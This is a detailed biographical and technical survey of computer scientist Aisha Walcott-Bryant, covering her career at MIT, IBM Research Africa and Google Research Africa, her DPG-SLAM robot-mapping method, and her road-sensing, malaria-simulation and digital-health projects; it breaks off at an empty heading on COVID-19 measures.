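# Aisha Walcott-Bryant: career and research, from robot mapping at MIT to Google Research Africa

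## Education, positions and honors

Aisha Walcott-Bryant is a computer scientist who heads Google Research Africa, which has teams in Accra, Ghana, and Nairobi, Kenya. She earned a doctorate in robotics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where she worked on keeping a robot's map correct while the building around it changes. Before joining Google, she worked on smart-city projects in Spain and then for years at IBM's research laboratory in Nairobi, where her research included road traffic, health and water. She is listed as Aisha Walcott on her theses and in several conference listings.

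Walcott-Bryant was Head of Google Research Africa as of February 2026, the latest firm date for her in that post. Google Research Africa released WAXAL, an open dataset of recorded speech in African languages, on 2 February, according to Condia's *WAXAL to help AI speak vernacular*. TechTrends' *Google and African Partners Launch WAXAL to Map 21 Languages Into the AI Future* quotes her on the launch under that title. She probably still holds the post, though a quotation from February is not proof of who held it at the end of the year.

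Most public information about Walcott-Bryant's career comes from short conference speaker biographies. These are good evidence of what she did but rather poor evidence of when, because organizers tend to reuse old text. Several steps in her career can therefore be dated only to a range.

### Degrees

Walcott-Bryant earned a master's degree and a doctorate in MIT's Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science. Her master's thesis, advised by Brian Williams, was on how a rescue robot can plan its tasks and its route together (Walcott, 2004). For her doctorate, she moved from planning what a robot should do next to working out where it is. She did this research at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory under John Leonard, and her thesis was *Long-term robot mapping in dynamic environments* (Walcott, 2011). MIT's library records confirm the dates of both theses.

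There is weaker evidence for her first degree. The Org's *Aisha Walcott-Bryant*, an entry in an online directory of company staff, lists a Bachelor of Science in computer science from Clark Atlanta University, a historically Black university in Georgia, but gives no year. Her conference biographies mention only the MIT doctorate. Nothing contradicts the Clark Atlanta degree, and it is unlikely to be made up. But the same entry gives a patent total well above the number of US grants in her name, so it is less reliable than a university's own record.

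### From Spain to Nairobi

Before IBM she worked in Spain, at the technology center Barcelona Digital and the telecommunications company Telefónica. The fullest account of this work is in the biography printed with *AI + Africa = Global Innovation*, the abstract of a talk she gave in 2020. It describes projects on physical systems for engaging with social media and on software that recommended trips using several means of transport. The trip-planning work seems in hindsight to connect to her first job in Nairobi, which was also about how people move through cities.

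The biography places all this before her time at IBM but gives no dates. If the Spanish work followed her doctorate, as would be usual, it probably lasted no more than a year or two, because she seems to have reached Africa by about 2013. Some of it may have overlapped with her last years as a student.

IBM announced in 2012 that IBM Research, its network of laboratories, would open a site in Nairobi, the network's twelfth and its first in Africa, as Gomes (2013) reported for Stanford's business school. The laboratory opened on November 7, 2013, on the campus of the Catholic University of Eastern Africa, according to Innovation Village. IBM later added a second African site, in South Africa. In Deep Learning Indaba's *Chief Scientist, IBM Research Africa*, the scientist who took that post in 2016 listed the Kenyan laboratory's fields as health care, financial services, the public sector,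 blockchain, and water and agriculture. The South African laboratory worked on health care, cities and astronomy.

Walcott-Bryant cannot have joined IBM's Nairobi laboratory before 2012, because IBM had no laboratory there until then. A biography from the first half of 2023, in Deep Learning Indaba's *Keynote Announcement* (2023), credits her with "over a decade of experience working in Africa." Read literally, that means she was working in Africa by the first half of 2013, before the Nairobi building opened, and so was probably among the laboratory's earliest staff. But the phrase is approximate, and some of those years may not have been at IBM.

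In December 2017 the US patent office granted the earliest patent that the index Patent Leaderboard lists in her name, on how vehicles can respond to road conditions. She also led road transport work when she arrived at IBM, according to the biography for *Invited talk by Aisha Walcott*, a 2021 ICLR workshop talk. Patents usually take more than a year to issue, so she had very likely started work in Nairobi by 2016. A start in 2012 or 2013 fits all of this, but the evidence only firmly supports a range from 2012 to about 2016.

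At IBM, she first worked on mobility and transportation. By February 2020 she managed the laboratory's AI Science and Engineering team (Next Einstein Forum, *Aisha Walcott-Bryant*, 2020), whose projects covered maternal and newborn health, family planning, disease-control planning, and water. By 2022 her work covered climate and cloud computing as well as health.

In 2021 AMLD, a series of conferences on applied machine learning, listed her as a manager and a Senior Technical Staff Member. The latter is a senior rank on IBM's technical career ladder, below Distinguished Engineer and IBM Fellow. IBM awards it for technical standing, not for running a team. The title's absence from her earlier biographies is weak evidence that she was promoted in 2020 or 2021, because her 2021 ICLR workshop biography lacks it too.

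### Google

She was still at IBM on April 1, 2022, when she gave a talk on AI and global health in the University of Illinois School of Information Sciences' *Responsible DS + AI Speaker Series* (2022). She had probably left by that autumn. The *Call for Post-Conference Workshops* from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences, lists her as a workshop chair affiliated with Google Research, and the organizers took proposals from September 19 to October 21, 2022. This is not quite proof, because the call is undated and her affiliation may have been changed later.

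The biography in the Deep Learning Indaba announcement sets a firmer limit. The organizers posted it on June 15, 2023, and it lists her as a Senior Staff Research Scientist and head of Google Research Kenya. But it also refers to a conference in Rwanda as still "to be held" in May 2023. It was almost certainly written before that May, and she must already have had the Kenya title. She therefore moved to Google between April 2022 and the spring of 2023, most likely in mid-2022.

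Senior Staff Research Scientist is also a rank on a technical ladder, above Staff and below Principal, while "Head of Google Research Kenya" described her job. Google opened its Accra research center in 2018, at least four years before she joined. In a May 2022 review of the company's research in Africa (Google, 2022), Vice President Yossi Matias described research in Accra and a newly announced product development center in Nairobi, but mentioned no research team in Kenya. The Nairobi research team may have formed around the time she joined, and perhaps was even built around her, but this is only an inference from an omission in a corporate blog post.

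"Kenya" became "Africa" in Walcott-Bryant's title sometime between the spring of 2023 and July 2025. The earliest dated use of the new title is on Google's blog, where she signed Walcott-Bryant and Matias (2025), *5 ways we’re bringing AI innovations to people across Africa*, as Head of Google Research Africa on July 24, 2025. GeoAI Africa's *Keynote Announcement* also uses the Kenya title, but the page is undated and doesn't narrow the range, because its biography repeats the 2023 text word for word and still describes the Rwandan conference as upcoming.

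The new title appears to have widened her responsibility from one country to the whole African group. According to Google Research's undated *Africa team* page, the group has more than 20 people across Accra and Nairobi, including researchers, engineers, program managers and research residents. It works on short-range weather forecasting, mapping buildings from satellite images, food security, and speech and translation for African languages.

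### Honors and service

Her group at IBM received an honorable mention at the 2019 health informatics conference ICHI for "Enabling Care Continuity Using a Digital Health Wallet." Her biographies, including those from 2021 onward, list no other award.

In 2019 Walcott-Bryant was one of six keynote speakers at the Deep Learning Indaba, an annual gathering of Africa's machine-learning researchers, alongside the sociologist Ruha Benjamin and Richard Socher, then chief scientist of Salesforce. The Next Einstein Forum, which promotes science in Africa, listed her as a speaker for the African launch of International Mathematics Day in March 2020. Her most prominent invitation was to ICLR 2020, held online from April 26 to 30. The conference had eight keynotes, according to AIhub's *Summarising the keynotes at ICLR* (2020), and hers was on AI for global health with a focus on Africa. In 2021 she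 spoke at AMLD's African conference and at the ICLR workshop on AI for public health.

Her conference work is arguably better evidence of her standing, because it involves judging or organizing other people's research. She was a program co-chair of the 2022 International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA), one of the largest meetings in robotics. The appointment brought her back to the field of her doctorate after years of projects on traffic, health and water. In her AMLD biography, she linked the role to a wish to engage "the African community in AI, robotics, and automation."

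She was one of four workshop chairs for ICLR 2023, which met in Kigali, Rwanda. The chairs select the workshops, which are smaller, single-theme sessions held around the main conference. In *Announcing the Accepted Workshops at ICLR 2023*, Walcott-Bryant, Cintas and colleagues reported that they received 51 proposals and accepted 26, five of them fully virtual. They wrote that they wanted a mix of theory, applications and multidisciplinary work that would broaden the conference's community. ICLR's *Organizers* lists her as one of five workshop chairs for ICLR 2024.

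By 2023 she sat on the board of the data science doctoral program at the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences (AIMS), a network of postgraduate centers. The Org also mentions contributions to the Robotics and Automation Society of the engineering association IEEE, but does not describe or date them.

### Patents

The Org credits her with over 35 patents and 30 publications, but Patent Leaderboard, a third-party index, lists 23 US patents under her name, issued between December 2017 and May 2025.

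The figure of 23 slightly overstates the number of inventions, because the patents have only 21 distinct titles. Two patents from late 2021 share the title "Moving traffic obstacle detection and avoidance" and the same inventors, and two more, from 2020 and 2021, share the title "Multi agent consensus resolution and re-planning." US law lets an applicant obtain a second patent, with different claims, on an invention already described in an earlier filing, which probably explains both pairs.

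The index lists only granted patents, while the figure of 35 may include pending or abandoned applications, which biographies often count as patents. The higher figure may also include foreign patents on the same inventions, and the index may have missed a grant under a variant of her name. The defensible figure is still 23 granted US patents on roughly 21 inventions.

Each patent names at least two other inventors. The first five, up to April 2019, concern roads or vehicles, which matches her biography's account of how she began at IBM. The first health patent, from August 2019, is for an infrared device that finds gaps in mosquito nets. Later patents mostly concern health, from curating data on public-health measures to training a lazy eye, but a few do not, such as one for a method of processing and refilling liquid bottles.

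Seven of the 23 patents date from 2023 or later, when she was at Google. Their co-inventors are her IBM colleagues, so these appear to be IBM inventions whose patents were slow to be granted, rather than work from Google. A grant means that an examiner accepted the claims as new and not obvious, but it doesn't show that anyone built the invention or that it worked.

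## Robot planning and mapping at MIT

Walcott-Bryant's two MIT theses are both about robots that have to work without a person steering them.

### A planner for rescue robots

Robots used at the World Trade Center site after September 11, 2001, showed that they could help in searches too dangerous for people. But a robot that depends on a remote operator, and on a cable for power and communication, cannot go far. Walcott set out to give a rescue robot enough autonomy to plan its own mission.

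A mission plan must specify both a robot's activities and its routes, and each choice affects the other. For example, a robot might be able to look for survivors with a quick sound check in the basement or a slower camera sweep upstairs. If the route to the basement is long, the camera sweep may take less time overall. A planner that chooses activities before routes can miss this faster option.

Her system combined model-based programming with randomized path planning. In model-based programming, engineers specify high-level control strategies and models of the system. Williams, Ingham and colleagues explain in *Model-Based Programming of Intelligent Embedded Systems and Robotic Space Explorers* that this spares engineers from reasoning through every interaction between sensors, processors and actuators. In Walcott's version, the program describes the possible strategies for a mission, and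 each activity has a cost and a location. A pre-planner looks for the lowest-cost strategy the robot can carry out. Routes come from a roadmap, which a randomized path planner builds by sampling positions at random and linking those the robot can travel between without hitting anything. The system interleaves the two kinds of planning, so one search chooses both the activities and the routes.

She wanted plans that were globally optimal and quick to compute. The random roadmap presumably limits optimality, because the search can only find the best plan among the routes in the roadmap.

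### Maps that assume a static world

Walcott-Bryant's doctorate was on mapping, which a robot planner depends on. Simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM) is the problem of building a map of an unknown place while working out one's own position in it. This is difficult because each task depends on the result of the other.

In *Long-term Robot Mapping in Dynamic Environments*, Walcott (2011) started from the pose graph, a standard approach to robot mapping. A pose is the robot's position and heading at one moment. Each node holds a pose and the laser scan the robot took there, and each constraint between two nodes records a measured displacement. These displacements come either from odometry, the robot's own record of its motion, or from scan matching, in which software finds the shift and rotation that best align two scans.

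Small errors add up along the path, so the estimated position drifts. When the robot returns to a place it has seen before, it can match the new scan against the old one and add a "loop constraint" between the two poses. The constraints will then disagree slightly, and the software looks for the path that fits them all best:

X* = arg min over X of [ Σᵢ eᵢᵀ Qᵢ⁻¹ eᵢ + Σₖ rₖᵀ Sₖ⁻¹ rₖ ]

with eᵢ = xᵢ − f(xᵢ₋₁, uᵢ) and rₖ = Tₖ − h(xₘ, xₙ).

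Here X is the whole path, X* is the best estimate of it, and xᵢ is the i-th pose. The control input uᵢ moves the robot from pose i−1 to pose i, and the function f predicts the resulting pose. The vector eᵢ is the difference between the estimated pose and the predicted one. Tₖ is the displacement from the k-th scan match, which links poses m and n. The function h computes the displacement between the current estimates of those poses, and rₖ is the difference between that displacement and Tₖ. Qᵢ and Sₖ are covariance matrices, which describe the typical size of the errors in motion and scan matching. Multiplying by their inverses gives precise measurements more weight. The superscript ᵀ means transpose. If the errors are Gaussian, the path that minimizes this sum is the most probable one.

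As a one-dimensional example of the formula, suppose odometry records 10 m out and 9.4 m back, while a scan match indicates that the robot is exactly where it started. The measurements disagree by 0.6 m. If all three are equally reliable, the best fit adjusts each by 0.2 m, putting the turning point at 9.8 m and the end at 0.2 m. If the scan match is much more reliable, the end moves to almost exactly zero and the turning point to about 9.7 m.

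The actual problem is nonlinear because its equations include sines and cosines of the robot's headings. To solve it, Walcott-Bryant used iSAM, an existing program by Michael Kaess and colleagues that updates the solution as measurements arrive.

Once the path is known, software makes the map by drawing every scan from its estimated pose. This works well if nothing moves, but a standard pose graph has no rule for discarding a scan, so a chair stays on the map after someone removes it from the room. People walking past are less of a problem, because they move while the robot is observing them and existing methods can filter them out. Walcott concentrated on "low-dynamic" objects, such as furniture, which stay still while the robot can see them and move when it is elsewhere, so the robot cannot distinguish them from walls in a single visit.

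Her example is the Reading Room at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL), where the robot made four passes and people rearranged two boxes between passes. The room held one box on the first pass, two on the second, one on the third and two on the fourth, each time in new places. An ordinary pose graph map of the four passes therefore shows six boxes, four of which are no longer there. The graph also grows with the distance the robot travels, even if the room stays the same size, and each new pass increases the computation needed to estimate the path.

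### How DPG-SLAM works

Her solution was Dynamic Pose Graph SLAM (DPG-SLAM). Earlier work by Peter Biber and Tom Duckett had kept several maps, in which old data faded at different rates. Walcott objected that the rates are hard to choose and that their method does not identify specific changes. DPG-SLAM instead discards data when a newer scan contradicts it, regardless of the data's age. This seems better for a building, where a wall can go unseen for weeks without moving.

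The method assumes that the space is indoors and flat, that the robot begins and ends each pass at a known home position, and that changes happen only between passes. The robot keeps two maps. The active map shows the place as it is now, including the walls seen on earlier passes, and the dynamic map records what appeared and disappeared over time.

The main difficulty is that a moved object and a position error can look alike in a laser scan. Walcott phrases this as "Am I lost, or has the world changed?" Her method estimates the path first and looks for changes afterwards. When a scan differs enough from the stored map, the robot starts a "pose chain," a run of new poses. It adds poses until it reaches a place it recognizes and can add a loop constraint. It goes back along the chain to compare scans only after correcting the path.

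For each pose in the chain, the program selects a submap, a set of older nodes whose scans cover the robot's current view. There may be a hundred candidates, most of them redundant, so the program stops adding nodes once they cover enough of that view, for instance 90%. It also uses a chi-squared test to reject any node whose position relative to the current pose is too uncertain.

The program then finds the points in the old and new scans that have no match. It divides the current view into narrow angular segments and counts those that contain unmatched points. In one of the thesis's illustrations, unmatched points fall in 9 of 20 segments, a change score of 45%. If the score exceeds a threshold, which was 20% in the Reading Room, the program labels the points by comparing two small grids, one from the old scans and one from the new:

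| Cell in the old scans | Cell in the new scan | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Occupied | New points are "added" |
| Occupied | Free | Old points are "removed" |
| Unknown | Occupied | New points are "static" |

A box that has moved produces removed points where it used to stand and added points where it stands now. Previously hidden space does not count as changed when the robot first sees it.

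Added and removed points both go into the dynamic map. To update the active map, the program has to deal with every older scan that shows the vanished object, including scans outside the submap. Throwing away whole scans would lose good views of the walls, so Walcott divided each scan into equal angular sectors. With five sectors, each covers 36 degrees of the laser's 180-degree view. The program turns off any sector that overlaps a removed point and never turns it back on. When too few of a node's sectors remain on, the node becomes inactive and its scan drops out of the active map.

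Inactive nodes still take up space in the graph, and their constraints still enter the path calculation. Deleting one could split the path, because it may be the only connection between two parts. The program therefore searches backward and forward from the inactive node along the same pass until it can link each end to a node from a more recent pass. It then deletes everything in between, unless the stretch is too long or the deletion would split the graph. This procedure adds at most two constraints, whereas marginalization, a standard alternative, adds constraints among the removed nodes' neighbors.

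Removing an inactive node can also remove good nodes, as the counts from the four-pass example show. Walcott ran both the full method and a variant, DPG-SLAM-NR, which updates the maps but never deletes anything.

| After pass | Nodes, no removal | Nodes, with removal | Nodes deleted so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 119 | 119 | 0 |
| 2 | 252 | 238 | 14 |
| 3 | 373 | 318 | 55 |
| 4 | 495 | 395 | 100 |

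The table in the thesis lists only 69 inactive nodes for the run with removal. That count appears cumulative, because in the largest experiments it can exceed the number of nodes left in the graph. If so, at least 31 of the 100 deleted nodes still held usable data.

### The experiments

She tested the method on two sets of laser data from B21 robots. In the Reading Room, which measured about 10.5 by 7.5 meters, the robot made 20 passes and covered 1.0 km while people moved the two boxes. Biber and Duckett had collected the other set at a robot laboratory at the University of Tübingen in Germany. Over five weeks, they drove a robot by hand through an L-shaped area of about 50 by 40 meters, where changes happened naturally. She used 60 passes from this set, a total of 7.4 km.

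With Kaess, Hordur Johannsson and her advisor John Leonard, she presented the work at IROS, a major robotics conference, in October 2012. Walcott-Bryant, Kaess and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamic Pose Graph SLAM*, reported these results:

| Data set | Version | Nodes | Constraints | Map error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading Room, 20 passes | No removal | 2,468 | 3,158 | 3.9–13.4 cm |
| Reading Room, 20 passes | With removal | 1,345 | 1,647 | 3.4–13.3 cm |
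| Tübingen, 60 passes | No removal | 8,392 | 11,350 | Not measured |
| Tübingen, 60 passes | With removal | 4,511 | 5,809 | Not measured |

Removal cut the number of nodes by about 46% in both the Reading Room and Tübingen data sets, and the number of constraints by slightly more. The agreement is encouraging because the two data sets are so different, although the settings also differed. The Tübingen runs used eight sectors per scan and a change threshold of 30%, while the Reading Room runs used five sectors.

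The map error is the average distance between static points in the active map and the room's true walls, and the range shows how it varied over successive passes. Removal made no real difference to this error, especially given that the true wall positions were measured by hand. The error mainly tests the accuracy of the walls and gives little evidence of whether old boxes had disappeared. The evidence for that is the pictures of the maps, which show far less clutter than an ordinary pose graph map. There were no true positions to compare with at Tübingen, so the evidence for accuracy there is entirely visual.

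Early in the Reading Room run, the full method was slightly slower than the variant without removal because deleting nodes takes time. Walcott-Bryant and colleagues report that it was much faster later, and they plot the ratio of the two run times but give no overall figure. The evidence for Tübingen is less clear. Walcott writes that run time there "increased significantly with each iteration," which seems to conflict with her conclusion that removal greatly reduced computation. She may have meant that the savings increased.

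Removal also slows the graph's growth but does not stop it. Between the 4th and 20th passes through the Reading Room, the graph gained about 123 nodes per pass without removal and about 59 with it, although the room stayed the same size. A robot working there for years would therefore still end up with an unmanageable graph. Nodes become candidates for deletion only when something near them changes, so redundant scans accumulate in a corridor where nothing moves.

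The number of sectors per scan strongly affects both the map and the size of the graph. With one sector, any detected change discards the whole scan, which removes old boxes cleanly but also removes most earlier views of the walls. With twelve sectors, the walls come out clearly, but more remnants of old boxes remain. Using one sector also left a larger graph than using six. Although nearly every node became inactive, the program deleted only 382 nodes over 20 passes, compared with 1,046 with six sectors, because whole passes went inactive together and formed stretches too long for the deletion rule. Someone deploying the system would have to tune the number of sectors for each building, and the thesis offers no automatic way to do so.

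Walcott acknowledges three main faults, including "ghosting," in which some points from objects that are no longer there stay in the active map, usually because they lie in a sector that borders the removed points without overlapping them. The method also reports false changes at walls. Each new calculation of the path shifts the poses slightly, so points from two passes along the same wall may no longer line up. This is a weakness of estimating the path before the changes, since any error left in the path can be mistaken for a change. An average error of up to 13 cm matters for a method that depends on whether points coincide.

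The third fault occurs when deleting a constraint leaves a stretch of path with no loop constraint to hold it in place, so that part of the map drifts. In the case Walcott-Bryant shows, the drift affected only part of one pass, and later passes remained accurate. She and her colleagues expected repeated visits to minimize stale points and false changes. This is plausible for stale points, since the robot gets more chances to catch them, but less obvious for false changes, because each visit also adjusts the poses again.

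The Tübingen data also violated one of the method's assumptions. Part of the route ran past busy student offices, and people walking by left stray points in the scans. These points stayed in the active map unless they added up to a change of more than 30%. In another corridor, a new poster display hid the wall behind it. The old wall points remained, which was reasonable because the robot had no evidence that the wall was gone.

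The results support the claims that DPG-SLAM keeps a usable map of a changing indoor space and that deleting nodes roughly halves the graph with little loss of wall accuracy. They don't show that it was better than the alternatives of its time, because no experiment compares it numerically with another method for changing environments, not even with Biber and Duckett's method on their own dataset.

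### From laser points to objects

Walcott-Bryant and colleagues proposed next steps including three-dimensional mapping with cameras and building maps that represent places and objects. DPG-SLAM registers a removed box only as laser points that are present on one pass and missing on the next, and it has to find those points sector by sector in every scan that recorded them.

Leonard's group at MIT was still working on low-dynamic environments more than a decade later. In *Long-term Object-based SLAM in Low-dynamic Environments*, a doctoral thesis that Leonard also advised, Fu (2024) argues that unordered points, lines and planes carry too little meaning and lead to false estimates when a scene changes. Fu made objects the basic unit of the map and developed two ways of detecting changes, one for use after data collection and one for use while the robot is running.

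Fu also trained a neural network to produce a compact description of an object's full shape, which can replace a complete set of measured points. The system uses these descriptions to work out how the camera has moved, then adds the result to an ordinary pose graph as constraints. Recognizable objects therefore help the robot find its position as well as detect what has changed. The earlier work also used a pose graph, but here the map built on it is a lightweight collection of objects. In principle, this should make it easier to remove a box from the map once the box is gone, because the robot can delete one object, while DPG-SLAM would have to search many old scans for traces of it.

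## Road, malaria and health projects at IBM Research Africa

Walcott-Bryant had worked on robots that map buildings before she joined IBM's Nairobi laboratory, where she used garbage trucks to measure a city's roads. Her later projects at the laboratory dealt with malaria, patient records and COVID-19. She was first author of the road study but a co-author on most of the later papers, often while managing some of the people involved.

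### Living Roads

In a 2015 post for IBM, *Better roads are paved with big data analytics*, Walcott wrote that Nairobi produced 2,200 tons of waste a day and collected less than half of it. She said the city kept its garbage collection records by hand and needed a day to process them. A copy of the post now circulates on an unrelated blog.

Her team used the garbage trucks to study both the roads and the collection service. The researchers first drove their own cars around part of the city with the sensors and compared the readings with what they saw. They then mounted adapted smartphones on ten trucks. The phones sent their location, speed, acceleration, orientation and vibration over the mobile network to IBM's servers, which sent indicators and alerts to a fleet supervisor's tablet. According to Nation's *IBM's app to help Nairobi clear mountain of garbage*, she said at a demonstration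 that the system also checked whether dump sites were full and recorded how long trucks sat in traffic.

Walcott-Bryant, Bryant and colleagues (2017), in *The Living Roads Project*, reported sampling the phones' motion sensors 10 to 20 times a second and using the data to build models of road quality, driver behavior and fuel consumption for Nairobi's conditions. A rough surface shakes the phone, hard braking appears as a sharp deceleration, and the location readings tie both to a stretch of road. A truck going 30 km/h travels about 40 to 80 cm between samples, so a narrow pothole might produce only a reading or two. The data are therefore probably better for grading road segments than for measuring single holes.

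The team found relationships between driver behavior and road quality on these segments, but described its analysis of road quality, fuel and speed as preliminary. The relationships are hard to interpret because drivers slow down on bad roads, and a phone shakes more in a fast truck than in a slow one. A model has to separate the road's effect from the driver's.

IBM made a much bigger claim for the project in *Sanitation Workers*, saying that garbage collection rose from 800 to 1,400 metric tons per day "as a result" of the phones. Evans Ondieki, the county's environment executive, gave a smaller increase, from 800 to 1,200 tons, in CIO Africa's *Data collection technology by IBM Research Africa to curb garbage menace*. Neither account explains how the tonnage was measured.

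The city was also buying trucks. Walcott wrote that the fleet had grown by 300 percent, and Okuttah (2015) reported that the county had bought 31 trucks for 300 million shillings. If these are the same trucks, the fleet grew from about ten vehicles to about 40, and the pilot covered only a quarter of it. To account for an extra 600 tons, each of the ten pilot trucks would have to haul 60 more tons a day, or six more full loads for a ten-ton truck, which is hard to believe in Nairobi's traffic. IBM may have equipped more trucks later, since CIO Africa reported that the company was negotiating to cover the whole fleet.

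But the new trucks may not explain the whole rise either. According to IoT ONE's *Living Roads*, a copy of an IBM case study, the city had spent over $3 million on vehicles without seeing the improvement it expected. Ondieki told Okuttah that after the tracking devices went in, the county found drivers using its trucks to carry sand and building stone. Putting those trucks back on garbage duty would raise collection without new vehicles, and it would require only the location data, not the models of road quality.

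Nairobi's governor, Kidero, was enthusiastic about the ten-truck pilot in July 2015, but he gave no figure for extra waste collected in *Big Data Goes to Work in the Silicon Savannah*. The phones probably helped, but IBM's claim that more waste was collected "as a result" is unproven. Testing it would require at least the tonnage collected by tracked and untracked trucks over the same months.

### Choosing malaria measures by simulation

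Walcott-Bryant and her co-authors used a simulation to study malaria policy in *Novel Exploration Techniques (NETs) for Malaria Policy Interventions* (Bent, Remy and colleagues, 2018). They asked what share of a population should receive insecticide-treated bed nets and what share should have their homes sprayed. Because the simulation can run the same five years again under a different policy, they could isolate the effect of a policy. Oliver Bent of the University of Oxford was the first of the four authors, and Walcott-Bryant was the last.

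They used OpenMalaria, a public simulation model of malaria transmission, with settings for Rachuonyo South, a district in western Kenya. They treated the choice as a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown, noisy rewards. Each option was a pair of coverage levels, such as nets for 60% of people and spraying for 20%, and each try was a five-year simulation. The agent had to balance trying new pairs against refining the best one so far.

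The reward depends on disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which add the years of life lost to early death to the years lived with disability:

Cost per DALY averted = relative cost of the policy ÷ (DALYs with no intervention − DALYs with the policy)

Lower values are better. The costs include treating patients and the measures themselves, which cost $8.52 per net and $0.73 per person covered by spraying.

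Bent and colleagues compared three ways of searching:

- **Confidence bounds.** A Gaussian process, a statistical model that fits a smooth surface to noisy results, estimates the reward of every policy and how uncertain each estimate is. The program tries policies that could plausibly be very good, and also ones that could be very bad, so that it learns where the poor choices lie.
- **A genetic algorithm.** The program starts with a set of policies and gives those with better rewards a higher chance of becoming "parents." It mixes the coverage levels of two parents, adds small random changes and repeats the process with the new set.
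- **A policy gradient.** A neural network learns which policies to favor, with adjustments after each batch according to the rewards. Some of the time the program picks a policy at random, so that it keeps exploring.

They then fitted a Gaussian process to the results of each search and used it to identify the best policies. All three searches led to the same top three policies. The table gives the cost per DALY averted, with the number of DALYs averted in parentheses.

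| Policy | Confidence bounds | Genetic algorithm | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain nets, stop spraying | $28.9 (11,800) | $25.5 (8,690) | $27.6 (11,600) |
| Maintain nets, reduce spraying | $30.1 (12,300) | $26.8 (11,600) | $30.2 (11,000) |
| Increase nets, stop spraying | $30.9 (13,000) | $28.3 (11,700) | $30.3 (13,800) |

An earlier study by human experts, using the same model of the district, had found that the existing policy of nets for 56% of people and spraying for 70% was the most cost-effective. Bent and colleagues allowed a wider range of choices and concluded that the district could save money on spraying. They also questioned the common advice to maximize net coverage first. They suggested that, past a certain level of net coverage, spraying 20–30% of households might be a better use of a small budget than more nets.

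The evidence for that last suggestion is weak. It rests on the gap between the second and third rows, which is only $0.10 in the policy gradient search and at most $1.50 in the others. Estimates for a single policy differ by more than that between searches. All three searches gave the same order, which is some support, but they shared a simulator and its assumptions.

A policy can also have a low cost per DALY averted without averting the most DALYs. In the confidence-bounds results, moving from the first policy to the third averts about 1,200 more DALYs for about $50 each. A government that could afford this might well prefer the third policy, and the paper recommended more nets if more money was available.

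The problem was small enough that it hardly needed a clever search. Two coverage levels, varied in steps of ten percentage points, give only 121 combinations. One simulation of 100,000 people took days, but the team's four machines had 256 processor threads in total, enough to run all the combinations at once. Search methods would matter more with additional measures or if particular households were targeted, which the team had in mind but did not test. The team also did not vary the timing of the measures and studied only one district.

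Zou, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Malaria Control*, objected that a bandit "myopically ignores the delayed impact" of interventions. For instance, heavy spraying may breed resistant mosquitoes and cause an uncontrolled spread of malaria years later. They instead treated malaria control as a Markov decision process, in which a planner chooses coverage each year and each choice can affect later years. Their program learned to predict the next year from the current one and searched sequences of choices, with a bonus for exploring where its predictions were uncertain. It learned policies within 20 trial runs.

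The objection is only partly right. The bandit's reward came from a full five-year simulation, so any harm that OpenMalaria simulated within those years already counted against a policy. The agent was limited instead by having to make a single choice at the start, so it could not, for example, spray heavily for a year and then stop. The newer method also looked only five years ahead, so it would miss resistance that appeared later.

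In *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning for Malaria Control*, Makondo, Folarin and colleagues, several of whom worked at IBM Research Africa, tested how much the formulation of the problem matters. They gave each method 400 five-year trials. The best learning algorithm scored just above 300 when it had to repeat one policy every year and around 350 when it could choose separately for each year. A version that also linked the years did slightly better, sometimes passing 500. None of the learning algorithms beat Bayesian optimization, which treated the coverage levels for the five years as ten numbers to tune and averaged over 400.

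Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from letting the policy vary by year, which supports part of the criticism of the original bandit. The test provides little evidence about mosquito resistance, because the only state available to the planner was the year, which advanced regardless of the planner's actions.

There is no public evidence that a health ministry used the results. Researchers continued to use the simulator, including as a task in KDD Cup 2019, a data-science competition.

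### The digital health wallet

The digital health wallet was meant for patients whose records are scattered among clinics that don't share them. In *Addressing Care Continuity and Quality Challenges in the Management of Hypertension*, Walcott-Bryant, Ogallo and colleagues (2021) studied this problem at 18 private pharmacies, clinics and outpatient departments in Nairobi. Five nurses interviewed 18 care providers, watched them act out consultations and toured the facilities. The team also interviewed eight business leads.

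The providers said records were difficult to move between institutions, so patients sometimes repeated tests and paid for them again. Each of the 18 facilities used different guidelines for high blood pressure. Fifteen relied entirely on appointments to educate and help patients, although a consultation could cost up to $40 and most patients paid out of pocket.

The wallet has three parts. Patients have a phone app that shows their health records and who has looked at them. Care providers have a tablet app for recording each visit and requesting access to a patient's history. A platform behind the two apps exchanges data and can guide staff through the steps of a visit, such as triage, consultation and laboratory tests.

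If a second clinic wants records from the first, it must send a request, which the patient can approve or refuse. The system logs consent and access on a blockchain, a ledger that several organizations maintain jointly. The medical data stay in ordinary databases, and the ledger holds only encryption keys, links and descriptions of events. This is sensible, since sensitive records may need correction or deletion and the ledger is hard to alter. A conventional database could also enforce consent, but the clinics would have to trust whoever ran it.

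The design addresses only part of what came up in the interviews, which led to 22 recommendations. Six of these directly involved health information systems. The others included cheaper medicines, wider insurance coverage and compulsory training, which an app cannot provide.

IBM researchers had first presented the wallet in 2019, in the paper that earned the ICHI honorable mention. Nation listed eleven authors for the paper, including Walcott-Bryant, all from IBM Research Africa. In early 2021 the team was testing whether the system was feasible for use in caring for patients with HIV who also had high blood pressure or diabetes.

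Two years later, *Analysis of user interactions with a digital health wallet for enabling care* (Wachira, Ogallo and colleagues, 2023) reported results from a feasibility study in Kenya. Walcott-Bryant was the last of eleven authors. The pandemic had made ordinary clinical studies difficult, so the team analyzed the software's logs. Nurses used every part of the interface relevant to triage, while patients used 67% of the parts relevant to them and clinicians used 43% of theirs. The logs can't show whether clinicians found the rest unnecessary or confusing, or went back to paper.

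Wachira and colleagues also used the Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two sequences differ, to compare the order in which people worked with the order the software was designed for. Nurses deviated by 42% and clinicians by 36%, mostly because they went back to earlier steps. These figures may overstate how disorderly the work was. If the planned order is A-B-C-D-E and a nurse returns once to the start, the first five steps might be A-B-A-B-C, which differ from the plan in three of five positions.

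The study shows that people could at least partly use the wallet in real care, but it did not measure whether the wallet prevented repeated tests or improved blood pressure.

### Tracking governments' COVID-19 measures

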